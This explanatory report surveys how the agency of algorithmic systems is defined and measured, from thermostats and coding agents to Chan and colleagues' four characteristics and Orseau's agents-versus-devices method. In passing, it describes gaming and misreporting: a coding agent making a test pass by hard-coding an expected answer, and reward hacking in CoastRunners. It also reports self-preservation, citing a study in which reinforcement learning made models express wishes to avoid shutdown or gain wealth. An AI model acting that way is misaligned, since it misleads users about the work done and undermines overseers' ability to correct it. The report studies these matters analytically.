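# Defining and measuring the agency of algorithmic systems

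## What it means to call a program an agent

In computer science, an agent is roughly a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of some goal. Agency is whatever property makes a system an agent. Researchers have argued for decades about what that property is and still disagree. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), a public database of 67 deployed systems as of the end of 2024, begins by acknowledging that "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition.

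A household thermostat senses the temperature and switches a boiler on and off. A language model with access to a programmer's tools reads code, edits it and runs it. Whether either is an agent depends on the definition, and the choice of definition has consequences. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) deliberately use the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, and they want people to anticipate the harms that follow when developers lack that control. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) warn that companies have an incentive to convince the public that their models are agents, because the models can then take the blame in the companies' place. Some philosophers hold that a rich enough form of agency would give a system interests that count morally, whether or not it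 is conscious, and a definition that includes thermostats would be a poor basis for deciding which systems have such interests.

### A thermostat and a coding agent

An ordinary room thermostat, set by a householder to 20 °C, has one sensor, for air temperature, and one output, a switch that controls the boiler. The switch closes when the reading falls below 19.5 °C, so that the boiler heats the room, and opens when the reading rises above 20.5 °C. Between those values the switch stays as it is, which keeps the boiler from turning on and off rapidly. The device stores only the set temperature and the position of the switch, so it has no record of earlier readings and no model of the room. It never changes its own rule, and nobody approves its individual actions.

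The coding agent is a language-model agent, meaning a large language model connected to tools so that its outputs take effect outside the conversation. The software around the model is called scaffolding. A user types a task, such as fixing a date function that fails in leap years. The scaffolding gives the model this task and a description of the available tools, which can search, open and edit files, run commands and run tests. The model produces text requesting one of these actions, and the scaffolding carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message or reaches a step limit. The model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, do not change during the run. The growing transcript and the files carry information from one step to the next. An important setting is whether the user must approve every edit and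 command or lets the agent run unattended.

Even people who build and catalogue such tools must use judgement to decide which ones count as agents. Casper and colleagues excluded from their index coding systems that only propose fixes for reported problems, reasoning that these cannot take on an open-ended range of tasks. Under this rule, a general-purpose coding agent qualifies but a bug-fixing bot does not, even if both run the same loop.

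### Autonomy, responsibility and consciousness

People most often confuse agency with autonomy, which means operating without human direction or intervention. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, many of which run with little human involvement but act only within the factory, on the product they are making. They consider these robots autonomous but deny that they have agency. A thermostat that nobody touches all winter seems similar. The coding agent under step-by-step approval is close to the reverse, because it can work out where the bug is but cannot change a file without a person's consent.

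Part of the trouble is that "autonomy" has another technical use, tied to learning. In the 2021 edition of their standard AI textbook, which Chan and colleagues quote, Russell and Norvig say that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. By that measure, the thermostat has no autonomy, however long it runs alone, because its designer supplied its whole rule.

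Calling something a moral agent means that its actions can be right or wrong, which is a much stronger claim than calling it an agent. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents mostly placed moral responsibility on the developers. Chan and colleagues want responsibility to stay with the humans behind a system even when the system is called an agent, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee does harm.

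In his contribution to *AI & Agency* (Newman, Birhane and colleagues, 2019), a set of short essays from several disciplines, Osonde Osoba argues that the concept of agency is mainly useful for assigning responsibility. He calls agency "closer to a useful fiction" and says explicitly that it is not about independence, since outside influence on agents is normal. He does require that a responsible entity be able to modify its actions in response to such influence. The coding agent arguably meets this condition in a thin sense, because it changes course when the user objects, but it is hard to see what would count as a penalty for it. Osoba disagrees with Chan and colleagues, but more about what the word is for than about what any system can do.

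Some philosophical work connects agency with feelings and subjective experience, but Chan and colleagues leave experience out, and none of the main computer-science definitions of the 1990s requires it.

### Acting on someone else's behalf

The word "agent" has two everyday senses: one that acts, such as a chemical agent, and one that acts in place of another with permission, such as an estate agent. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) trace most technical definitions to one or both of these senses. They treat the first as basic because acting for another is still acting.

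Economists built principal-agent theory on the delegation sense. A principal, such as a company's shareholders, hands a task to an agent, such as its manager. The principal does not tell the agent how to do the task, and the two have different incentives and information, so the agent can serve its own ends in ways the principal cannot easily see. Chan and colleagues apply the theory to software, with humans as principals and algorithmic systems as agents. It fits the coding agent well. The user wants a correct date function but may see only that the tests pass, and an agent can make a test pass by writing in the expected answer for that one date.

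The thermostat fits less well. The householder delegates a task to it and stops watching the temperature, but the manufacturer has left it no choice about how to do the job. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in lecture slides on agents, discuss a similar case, a small Unix program delegated the task of watching for incoming email and flagging it. They class it as a trivial agent because its decision making is trivial. A program can work on someone's behalf however much or little it decides for itself.

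### Dennett's three stances

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) starts from the person predicting a system's behavior and distinguishes three strategies they can use. Someone who takes the physical stance works out what the system is made of and what acts on it, then applies the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes the system will behave as designed. Almost anyone can use this strategy to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. The strategy fails outside the conditions the system was designed for, so predicting what a clock full of liquid helium will do requires the physical stance.

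To use the intentional stance, a predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Dennett applies this strategy to people, clams, chess computers and thermostats. For example, someone using it would predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. On Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in quantity this way is a believer in the full sense. He therefore holds that whether a system has beliefs is an objective matter, but that only someone using the strategy can detect them.

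The intentional stance seems to work on far too many systems. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) repeats an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want current. This description is consistent and fits everything the switch does, but it gains us nothing because we already have a simpler mechanical account. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore define an agent more narrowly, as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. The thermostat does not qualify, since two temperature thresholds describe it completely. The coding agent probably does. Its makers can describe its loop exactly, but the practical way to predict which file it will open next is to ask what it is trying to fix and what it has read so far.

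McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, held that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs and wants to a machine, provided one does it conservatively. In a passage that Wooldridge and Jennings quote, he adds that this is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we know incompletely.

Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason for treating the cases differently. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just that range of behaviour. "It wants food" identifies what the behaviours have in common, which the chemical explanations do not. A mechanical explanation of the thermostat has no such gap, because one mechanism covers every closing of the switch. The coding agent is more like the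 animal. Every step in its bug hunt can be explained as a network computing its next output, but so can the same model's writing of a poem, so this explanation does not identify what the steps towards the repair have in common.

### Definitions from the 1990s

When software agents became fashionable in the 1990s, several researchers tried to set conditions for calling a program an agent. The most permissive came from the 1995 edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, which defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors. Franklin and Graesser object that every program qualifies if the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output. Russell and Norvig might not have seen this as a problem, since they meant the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world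 into agents and everything else.

Maes (1995), in *Artificial life meets entertainment*, set more conditions. She defined autonomous agents as computational systems that inhabit a complex, dynamic environment, sense and act autonomously in it, and by doing so "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are ...".

Wooldridge and Jennings offered a weak and a strong notion. The weak one has four conditions:

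- autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly humans, through some kind of communication language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness: it does more than respond, and takes the initiative towards goals.

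A system meets the strong notion if people also conceptualise or implement it using concepts they normally apply to humans, such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation.

Franklin and Graesser defined autonomous agents in a way meant to separate them from ordinary programs. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda (which a designer may have built in), and affects what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until it is called again. Under this definition, whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

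| Definition | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Agent: it has a sensor and a switch | Agent |
| Maes | Doubtful: a room's temperature changes, but is hardly a complex environment | Agent when it runs unattended |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak | Not an agent: no communication language, no initiative | Agent when it runs unattended |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong | Not an agent: it fails the weak conditions | Agent if its makers or users describe it in terms of plans and beliefs |
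| Franklin and Graesser | Agent, at the lowest end | Agent during a run; idle between tasks, like the payroll program |

Franklin and Graesser accept that a thermostat is an agent under their definition, and concede that their class of agents is too large to be useful without further requirements. The thermostat meets their definition because its actions affect what it later senses, but it shows none of the initiative that Wooldridge and Jennings require. The coding agent fits all the definitions better. Wooldridge and Jennings already discuss "softbots", programs of the early 1990s that acted through Unix commands for moving or compressing files and sensed through commands for listing them. A coding agent acts and senses in much the same way, with a language model choosing the commands.

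Jeffrey Bradshaw, introducing the 1997 collection *Software Agents*, noticed that such definitions mix two approaches. One can describe agency, by listing the software's attributes, or ascribe it, by reporting how someone finds it useful to regard the software. The definition from Franklin and Graesser is nearly all description. Dennett's stance is ascription, checked by how well it predicts. The strong notion combines the two, since "conceptualise" refers to the people and "implement" to the code. If agency is only ascribed, then people attribute it to a system and the system itself does not have it, as Timaite and Castelle argue.

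### Policies, utility functions and tests

Attempts to define agency precisely borrow mathematical terms such as "policy", the rule by which a system turns what it observes into what it does. The thermostat's entire policy is its pair of thresholds, 19.5 and 20.5 °C. The coding agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next output given the transcript so far, and nobody can write it out as a readable rule.

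A utility function U represents a goal by giving every outcome a numerical score. A system that maximises expected utility picks the action a with the highest value of Σ P(o | a) × U(o), which is the sum, over all outcomes o, of each outcome's score times its probability given the action. For the thermostat, a possible utility function is U = −|T − 20|, where T is the room temperature in degrees, so every degree away from 20 lowers the score by one point. An observer supplies this function, and nothing in the device computes it. Another function that also subtracts a little for fuel use might fit the behaviour about as well, and a function that scores all outcomes equally fits any behaviour.

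Reinforcement learning produces policies by trial and error. The learner acts, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Sutton and Barto's textbook, which Chan and colleagues quote, calls the learner "the agent", so in that field the word refers to a role in the set-up without implying anything further about the system. Developers also use the method on coding models, for instance by giving a reward whenever the tests pass, but this does not imply that the finished model has reward as its goal.

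Agency is hard to measure because some of its components can't be observed. An outsider can record an observable component directly, for example by logging whether a human approved each of the coding agent's commands. Unobservable components, such as goals, plans and beliefs, have to be inferred. Timaite and Castelle criticize Chan and colleagues' list of four characteristics that increase a system's agency for mixing the two kinds. To measure an unobservable component, researchers use a proxy, a recordable quantity that stands in for it. The number of steps that the coding agent completes without help could serve as a proxy for planning. But the count would be the same whether the agent carried out forty stages of a plan or ran the same failing test forty times.

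A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. The term comes from psychology, where tests of intelligence and anxiety raise the same difficulty. Suppose a test scores persistence towards a goal by how reliably a system gets back on course after a disturbance. A working thermostat would get a perfect score, because whenever an open window has cooled the room, it runs the boiler until the room is warm again. Readers who agree with Franklin and Graesser can accept this result, but those who think agency needs initiative will say the test measured temperature regulation. More trials would not settle the disagreement, because it is about what the test was supposed to detect.

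## Four characteristics that increase agency

The definitions of the 1990s tried to separate agents from ordinary programs. Chan and colleagues make no such attempt. They treat agency as a matter of degree and name four characteristics associated with having more of it, "particularly in combination". Their account covers algorithmic systems only, and they do not offer it as a theory of agency in people. The characteristics are:

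- underspecification: the degree to which the system can accomplish a goal that its operators or designers provide, without a concrete specification of how;
- directness of impact: the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening;
- goal-directedness: the degree to which it "acts as if it is designed/trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective";
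- long-term planning: the degree to which its developers designed or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in order to achieve a goal, to make predictions over a long time horizon, or both.

The list owes a good deal to principal-agent theory, in which the principal likewise leaves the method to the agent.

Chan and colleagues illustrate an increase in agency with the task of compiling a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, click on results, read the papers, look through their bibliographies, take notes and edit the text. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would do the rest itself. OpenAI's WebGPT, a language model that could search the web, already did this to some extent. This would save the user from having to say which papers were relevant, but would also take away their control over that choice.

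The paper doesn't go through the example one characteristic at a time, but three of the four clearly increase. The user specifies less, no human picks the papers, and the system chooses what to read next based on what it has already read. Goal-directedness is harder to judge, because a search engine already acts as if it were trained to return relevant pages.

The definitions also don't explain what it takes for a system to have a goal, though three of the four mention a goal or an objective. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) repeats an older complaint that definitions of agency rely on undefined words such as "action" and "goal", and counts the work of Chan and colleagues among recent attempts that have not helped much.

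### What an outsider can see

Timaite and Castelle object that the list mixes observable and unobservable properties. The sorting that follows is this report's interpretation and should not be attributed to them or to Chan and colleagues.

Directness of impact is the easiest to observe, because an outsider with access to the logs can record whether a human approved each action. It is harder to tell whether the human was paying attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a post about the company's own coding agent, users approve 97% of permission prompts. This makes a log full of approvals weak evidence of human control. It doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands and the company was arguing for a mode that dispenses with manual review. Directness can also vary widely between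 users of the same model. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant it more autonomy as they gain experience.

Underspecification is partly observable. An outsider can check whether the instruction explains how to do the task, but the explanation may be in the program's code or in thousands of worked examples in the training data. A householder tells a thermostat only what temperature to reach, but this request is less underspecified than it looks because the designer has already fixed the method.

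Under the "as if" definition, an observer must infer goal-directedness but doesn't have to find a goal inside the system. More than one objective can usually explain the same behaviour. A coding agent that edits a date function until the tests pass is acting as if its developers trained it to repair bugs, but also as if they trained it to make tests pass. An observer can tell these objectives apart only in a case where the tests pass and the bug remains.

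This definition of long-term planning depends on what a system was designed or trained to do, which developers know but outsiders often don't. It also fits badly with another part of the paper, where Chan and colleagues warn of "emergent agency", meaning agency that nobody deliberately built in. Their examples include language models trained to model internet text, which became much better at reasoning in sequence when the prompt included the words "let's think step by step". Read strictly, the definition excludes this ability, since nobody trained the models for it. But "trained to" means little more than "can" if it covers whatever training happens to produce.

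Casper and colleagues, who borrowed the four characteristics for their index, adopted something like the second reading. For them, a system has long-term planning if it can solve problems by reasoning about how to approach them, making a plan and carrying it out step by step. This seems an improvement, because an outsider can test it without knowing anything about the system's training. But it slightly changes the question, from what developers made a system for to what it can do.

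### Two systems the list cannot rank

Chan and colleagues give no scale for any characteristic, no weights and no rule for combining them. This matters little in the literature-review example, where nearly all the characteristics move in the same direction, but it is a problem for comparisons where they move in different directions.

A hypothetical company runs two systems. The Planner must cut the energy bill. It chooses its own methods and works out a two-year sequence of measures, each depending on the results of earlier ones, but the building manager must approve every action. The Cleaner is a script that deletes all files older than 90 days, every night, with nobody watching. The invented scores below rate both systems from 0 to 4 on each characteristic.

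| | Planner | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 4 | 0 |
| Directness of impact | 0 | 4 |
| Goal-directedness | 3 | 3 |
| Long-term planning | 4 | 0 |
| Average with equal weights | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Average with 70% of the weight on directness and 10% on each of the others | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Scores multiplied together | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the Planner has more agency. If directness carries more than 40% of the weight and the other three share the rest equally, the Cleaner has more. Multiplying the scores is one way to account for the phrase "particularly in combination", because each characteristic then amplifies the others, but it gives both systems zero agency. Nothing in the paper favours one of these calculations over another.

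The same difficulty arises with other words that depend on several factors, such as "healthy", which D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. If one person has a strong heart but bad joints, and another has a weak heart but good joints, who is healthier depends on how much weight each factor gets. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think several ways of weighting the factors are often acceptable. They lean towards saying that one of the two people is at least as healthy as the other but that it is indeterminate which. Some philosophers would instead say that neither is at least as healthy as the other. On either view, examining the Planner and the Cleaner more closely would not settle which has more agency.

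Strong Pareto is a rule for ranking things without weighting their dimensions. It ranks one thing above another overall if the first is better on at least one dimension and worse on none. Hedden and Muñoz defend the rule for comparisons of value in *Dimensions of Value*. Applied to agency, it ranks the literature-review system above the search engine, provided the literature-review system is at least as goal-directed. It does not settle whether the Planner or the Cleaner has more agency.

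A more ambitious rule would need more than an ordering of systems on each characteristic, or dimension. D'Ambrosio and Hedden adapt a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which applies when there are at least three things to rank and the gaps between them can't be measured within a dimension or compared across dimensions. Arrow's four conditions are that the rule must work for every possible set of orderings, must rank a system higher overall if it is ahead on every dimension, must compare two systems using only their own standings, and must not let a single dimension decide every comparison. No rule that meets all four always produces a complete and consistent ranking. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think the most attractive responses are to measure the dimensions more richly or to accept a ranking that is not fully complete and consistent.

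Some characteristics are probably easier to measure richly than others. The share of actions that a system takes without approval has a true zero, and 80% is twice 40%. Raters may only be able to rank systems as higher or lower in goal-directedness. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, point out that combining different scales seems to require either discarding information from the richer one or adding arbitrary numbers to the poorer one. They argue that overall comparisons are still possible in principle, but they don't recommend a method.

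*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including social agency and goal formation, and averages the ratings. This assumes that every dimension counts equally and that a step from 1 to 2 counts as much as a step from 3 to 4. Each system receives one average for periods when a user has given it something to do and another for idle periods. Claude Code scores higher than ChatGPT when engaged (2.29 versus 1.57) but lower when idle (0.57 versus 0.86). Presgraves declines to combine the two averages, so the scale doesn't rank either system above the other overall. The scores are also weak evidence about the products, because one person assigned them all, mostly from public documentation, and had developed the top-scoring system.

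Perhaps nobody needs a single number for an agent's overall agency. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that a theory of agency should be quantitative, so that people can detect when an agent's agency shrinks or grows, but that comparing agency across domains makes no sense. For example, whether a doctor has more agency than a lawyer depends on whether the problem is medical or legal.

### The factory robots

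Chan and colleagues say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but do not have agency. This is hard to conclude from their own list of characteristics. An unsupervised welding robot has high directness of impact, which they say corresponds most closely to autonomy. It also acts as if it was designed to achieve a quantifiable objective, such as a certain number of sound welds per hour. It scores low on underspecification and planning if engineers programmed every movement. If agency comes in degrees, a robot with this profile should have a little agency, not none.

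Multiplying the scores for the characteristics would preserve the verdict, since a zero for underspecification would make the total zero. But any system that needs human approval for every act would then have no agency either. Chan and colleagues might accept that. In a passing remark on autonomous weapons, they describe keeping a human in the loop as a way "to ensure all agency rests with human controllers". Yet this would mean that the Planner, with its two-year strategy, has no agency, which seems odd.

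Their stated reason is that the robots stay within the factory and affect only the product. This concerns the robots' environment and side effects, neither of which is among the four characteristics. Chan and colleagues come close to adding the environment when they contrast ordinary automated decision-making with systems that act "in an open-ended environment". *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), which also treats agency as a spectrum, counts a system as more agentic the more complex its environment is. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) names open environments as one of four properties of agentic systems, alongside persistence, autonomy and goal-directedness. If the environment were added to the four characteristics, the robots would rank low for the reason Chan and colleagues give, but there would be five characteristics to weigh.

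### The thermostat and the coding agent

The four characteristics apply to the two test systems as follows.

| | Thermostat | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: the designer fixed the method | High: the user describes the bug and the model looks for a repair |
| Directness of impact | High: no human stands between the switch and the boiler | Low when the user approves every edit and command; high when it runs unattended |
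| Goal-directedness | High: its behaviour closely fits one quantifiable objective, staying near 20 °C | Uncertain: its behaviour fits several objectives, some hard to quantify |
| Long-term planning | None | Some: later edits depend on earlier findings, within a single run |

The four characteristics do not clearly rank the coding agent above the thermostat, although almost anyone, presumably including Chan and colleagues, would say that the coding agent has more agency. The thermostat scores at least as high on directness. It may also score higher on goal-directedness as literally defined, because the definition depends on how far a system acts as if it were pursuing a particular quantifiable objective, not on how complicated that objective is.

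Suppose a generous rater scores the two systems equally on goal-directedness. Strong Pareto then ranks the unattended coding agent above the thermostat. If the user turns on step-by-step approval, the agent's directness falls below the thermostat's and the two can no longer be ranked. Whether a program that can find and repair a fault in unfamiliar code has more agency than a thermostat would then depend on a user setting. This is a good reason to report the four characteristics separately, because the separate entries in the table are still informative when the setting changes.

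### The harms predicted in 2023

Chan and colleagues drew up the list to anticipate harms. They distinguish agency from bugs, so a system can be harmful without being buggy.

Chan and colleagues begin with systemic and delayed harms, which are pervasive in society or appear long after their cause. One example is a rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher housing costs across the United States. They connect these harms most clearly to long-term planning. A recommendation system trained by reinforcement learning to increase engagement over a long period has an incentive to change its users' preferences and beliefs if doing so would make them engage more. The connection is plausible but loose. They concede that many of the harms attributed to social media do not involve algorithms trained to act over long horizons, and that the evidence for several of those harms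 is mixed.

The next harm is collective disempowerment, in which people lose the capacity to decide together how to govern themselves. This could happen if a society hands a whole function, such as setting tax policy, to a system at once, or if separate groups each delegate a little, none taking a risk large enough to worry about. Underspecification and directness of impact are linked to this harm because systems that need fewer instructions and less intervention seem fit for more important work. Long-term planning makes it worse because self-government requires people to understand why decisions are made, and explaining one decision may not explain the plan it belongs to.

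Power might also concentrate in the hands of a "coding elite" of developers, executives, investors and professors, though the link to agency here is indirect. Chan and colleagues argue that adding computing power and data is a significant way to make systems more agentic, that large companies are best placed to do this, and that the resulting systems could take over more of society's tasks. This argument depends little on any of the four characteristics, since it would apply about as well to any useful technology that is expensive to build.

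Finally, Chan and colleagues expect harms that nobody has yet identified, and they discuss two behaviours that could produce them. One is reward hacking, in which a system exploits its reward signal in an unforeseen way. In the video game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score left the track and kept circling, collecting points without finishing the race. They connect reward hacking to goal-directedness in particular. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, also links it to goal-directedness, but attributes it to a misspecified or underspecified task. There, "underspecified" means that the designers did not adequately describe what they wanted, as in the CoastRunners example. Chan and colleagues use "underspecification" to mean that the designers did not say how to achieve the goal, so a system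 can be underspecified in their sense and still have a precise goal.

The other behaviour is pursuing instrumental goals, such as acquiring money, that would help with almost any final goal. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express a wish to gain wealth or to avoid being switched off. They reason that this training plausibly increases agency, so the result is some evidence that agency and instrumental goals rise together. They also warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it. The evidence is also weak because they inferred the rise in agency from the training method, and their four characteristics came with no measure that could have confirmed it.

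### A threshold for deployment

Chan and colleagues call for metrics of agency, partly so that researchers can study when agency causes harm. They also suggest that society might agree on a threshold of agency above which systems could be barred from certain uses in consequential sectors such as energy, health care and criminal justice. They present this idea as preliminary and do not say where the threshold should lie.

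A threshold on overall agency requires a rule for combining the four characteristics, which the paper does not provide. A regulator could instead set a separate limit for each characteristic, but would then have to decide what happens when a system exceeds only some of them. If exceeding one limit is enough for a ban, hospitals might have to remove their thermostats, which score high on directness. If a system must exceed all four, the Cleaner could delete a hospital's records every night without breaking the rule. User settings complicate this further, because a coding agent could pass with approvals switched on and then run unattended on the ward's computers with them switched off.

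Casper and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o, rather than a numerical threshold, as the cut-off for their index. They excluded systems without a "meaningfully higher degree of agency" than ChatGPT-4o, judged on the four characteristics. This works for a database, where a misjudgment affects one entry, but a company facing a ban would want to know what counts as "meaningfully higher".

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, develop the threshold idea further. They propose stricter limits on agency in sensitive domains and an absolute ceiling beyond which developers would have to stop. They use different dimensions of agency: how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. They hope to measure these from a language model's internal activity, using small classifiers called probes, and to turn each one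 up or down. They give no values for the limits and say that the approach still needs empirical validation. Because each dimension would be adjusted separately, regulators would also have to decide how to weigh one against another, such as persistence against independence.

### Whether the word excuses the makers

Critics have argued that talk of AI agency is a myth that hides the people behind a system, including the badly paid workers who label its data. Chan and colleagues say they strongly agree with the points behind this argument but draw the opposite conclusion, because people who assume that an algorithmic system cannot have agency will not notice when they are handing over their own.

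Chan and colleagues' main reply is that the makers remain responsible, just as an employer who hires negligently remains responsible even when the employee made the decision. On this analogy, a developer who knows that a system will choose its own methods has more reason to check it before release. Chan and colleagues also want accountability to extend beyond individual developers to the economic incentives and company cultures that push developers to deploy.

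The reply shows that calling a system an agent is consistent with blaming the company that built it. It does less to address Timaite and Castelle's worry about how companies will use the word. Chan and colleagues chose "agency" to emphasize that developers do not fully control their systems, and a company might use the same point to defend itself in court.

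## Inferring agency from behaviour alone

Chan and colleagues called for metrics of agency but did not supply one. Five years earlier, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had proposed using a record of a system's inputs and actions to calculate the probability that it is an agent. The method formalises Dennett's intentional stance by comparing two descriptions of the same system, and the resulting probability is relative to the observer.

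A device description is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will mostly do whatever serves that goal best. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are the simpler description. AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go well without searching ahead, is simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line, while a mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

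### From a record to a probability

The observer does not know in advance which rule or which goal is the right one, and therefore averages over all the candidates:

- M_d = Σ w_d × d(actions | observations), summed over the device rules d;
- M_g = Σ w_u × π_u(actions | observations), summed over the goals u.

Here d(actions | observations) is the probability that rule d gives to the recorded actions, and π_u is the probability that an approximate optimiser of goal u would have acted that way. The weights w are the observer's prior opinions about the candidates, and each set adds up to 1. Orseau and colleagues then give the two averages, or mixtures, equal prior probabilities of ½. Bayes' rule yields

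P(agent | record) = ½M_g / (½M_d + ½M_g) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

Calculating M_g requires inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain observed behaviour. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) likens this to the way people work out each other's goals from what they do and say. Researchers normally use the technique to copy a skill. For example, in *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write candidate reward functions until one fits an expert's demonstrations. The functions are written as code so that people can read them.

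Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing a goal. Applied to the falling stone, it could infer a reward for reaching the ground. The device mixture provides a rival explanation of the behaviour without a goal.

Because real agents make mistakes, the agent description assumes that the system picks one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer does not know ε either, so Orseau and colleagues average over every value from 0 to 1.

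### The gridworld tests

The experimenters tested the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). They could steer the triangle along any path, so the results concern patterns of movement and not what produced them.

The device description uses only the kind of cell in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move, which together give 24 possible contexts. In each context, it starts by giving every move a probability of 1/4, then raises the probability of moves already made there. After six identical moves in a context, it gives that move a probability of 7/10. The agent description includes four possible goals, one per balloon, and uses the whole map to work out the best moves.

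The results below are negative log likelihoods, meaning −ln of the probability that each description assigned to the whole path. A smaller number means a better fit.

| Path | Device | Agent | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 0.00 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 1.00 |
| Slow route to the blue balloon, 66 steps | 83.53 | 72.04 | 1.00 |
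| Following the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 0.00 |
| Changing goals on the way, with switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | 1.00 |
| The same path, without switching | 64.49 | 92.14 | 0.00 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

The last column follows from the other two. For the random path, M_d / M_g = e^(144.11 − 141.64) = e^2.47, or about 11.8. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by M_g gives P(agent) = 1 / (1 + 11.8), which is about 0.08.

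Encouragingly, the method still classed the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. The inefficient route lowered the triangle's score, but not by enough to change the classification, because so few paths lead to that balloon.

The random path shows why the word "relative" matters in the paper's subtitle, *A Relative Definition of Agency*. An observer who gave every move a probability of 1/4 would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which beats both descriptions. The method still gives "device" a 92% probability because it assumes that one of the two mixtures is right. A high probability for either label therefore doesn't show that the label explains much, and it would be sensible to publish the raw likelihoods next to it.

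### How much the observer decides

The assumption of equal priors is the least serious problem. The straight path to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by a factor of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, so an observer who initially gave the triangle a 1% chance of being an agent would end up at about 91%. With a longer record of similar behaviour, the prior would matter even less.

The choice of goals matters much more. The path that changes direction halfway goes from almost certainly an agent's to almost certainly a device's if the observer stops allowing for changes of goal. Orseau and colleagues have a good reason to allow them, since people often switch goals, and their switching model makes a change less likely as time goes on. Still, the movements are identical in both rows of the table, so the different results come from the observer's assumption about goals.

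The circling path has the same difficulty. It fits none of the balloon goals, but it does fit the goal of completing laps, which was not on the list. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might say the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but argue that this description is unnecessary because a simple reactive rule explains the behaviour. They are probably right, but the experiment did not test this, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals.

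One way to avoid hand-picked lists is to include every computable rule. Orseau and colleagues consider a device mixture that does this, giving a rule whose program is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. They note that the same prior, due to Ray Solomonoff, could cover goals. The invariance theorem poses a problem for this approach. Under the theorem, roughly stated, translating between programming languages changes the length of a description by at most a constant.

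The set of all programs includes an interpreter for agents, which takes a goal, computes the best action at each step and outputs it. Formally, this interpreter is a device. Any agent description of length ℓ therefore has a device description of length ℓ + c that predicts the same behaviour, where c is the length of the interpreter. The agent description's advantage can never exceed c bits, or odds of 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. The value of c may be small, because a planner that tries every possible sequence of actions is a short program, though it is far too slow to run in practice.

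Devices that contain a planner run slowly, so one possible repair is to use the "speed prior", which penalises a program for its running time as well as its length. But the agent description is still not penalised for its planning, and Orseau and colleagues recognise that everything may now look like an agent. They suggest compensating by changing a goal's weight from 2^−ℓ to, for example, 2^−2ℓ. They do not derive the extra factor of 2, and a different factor would classify borderline systems differently.

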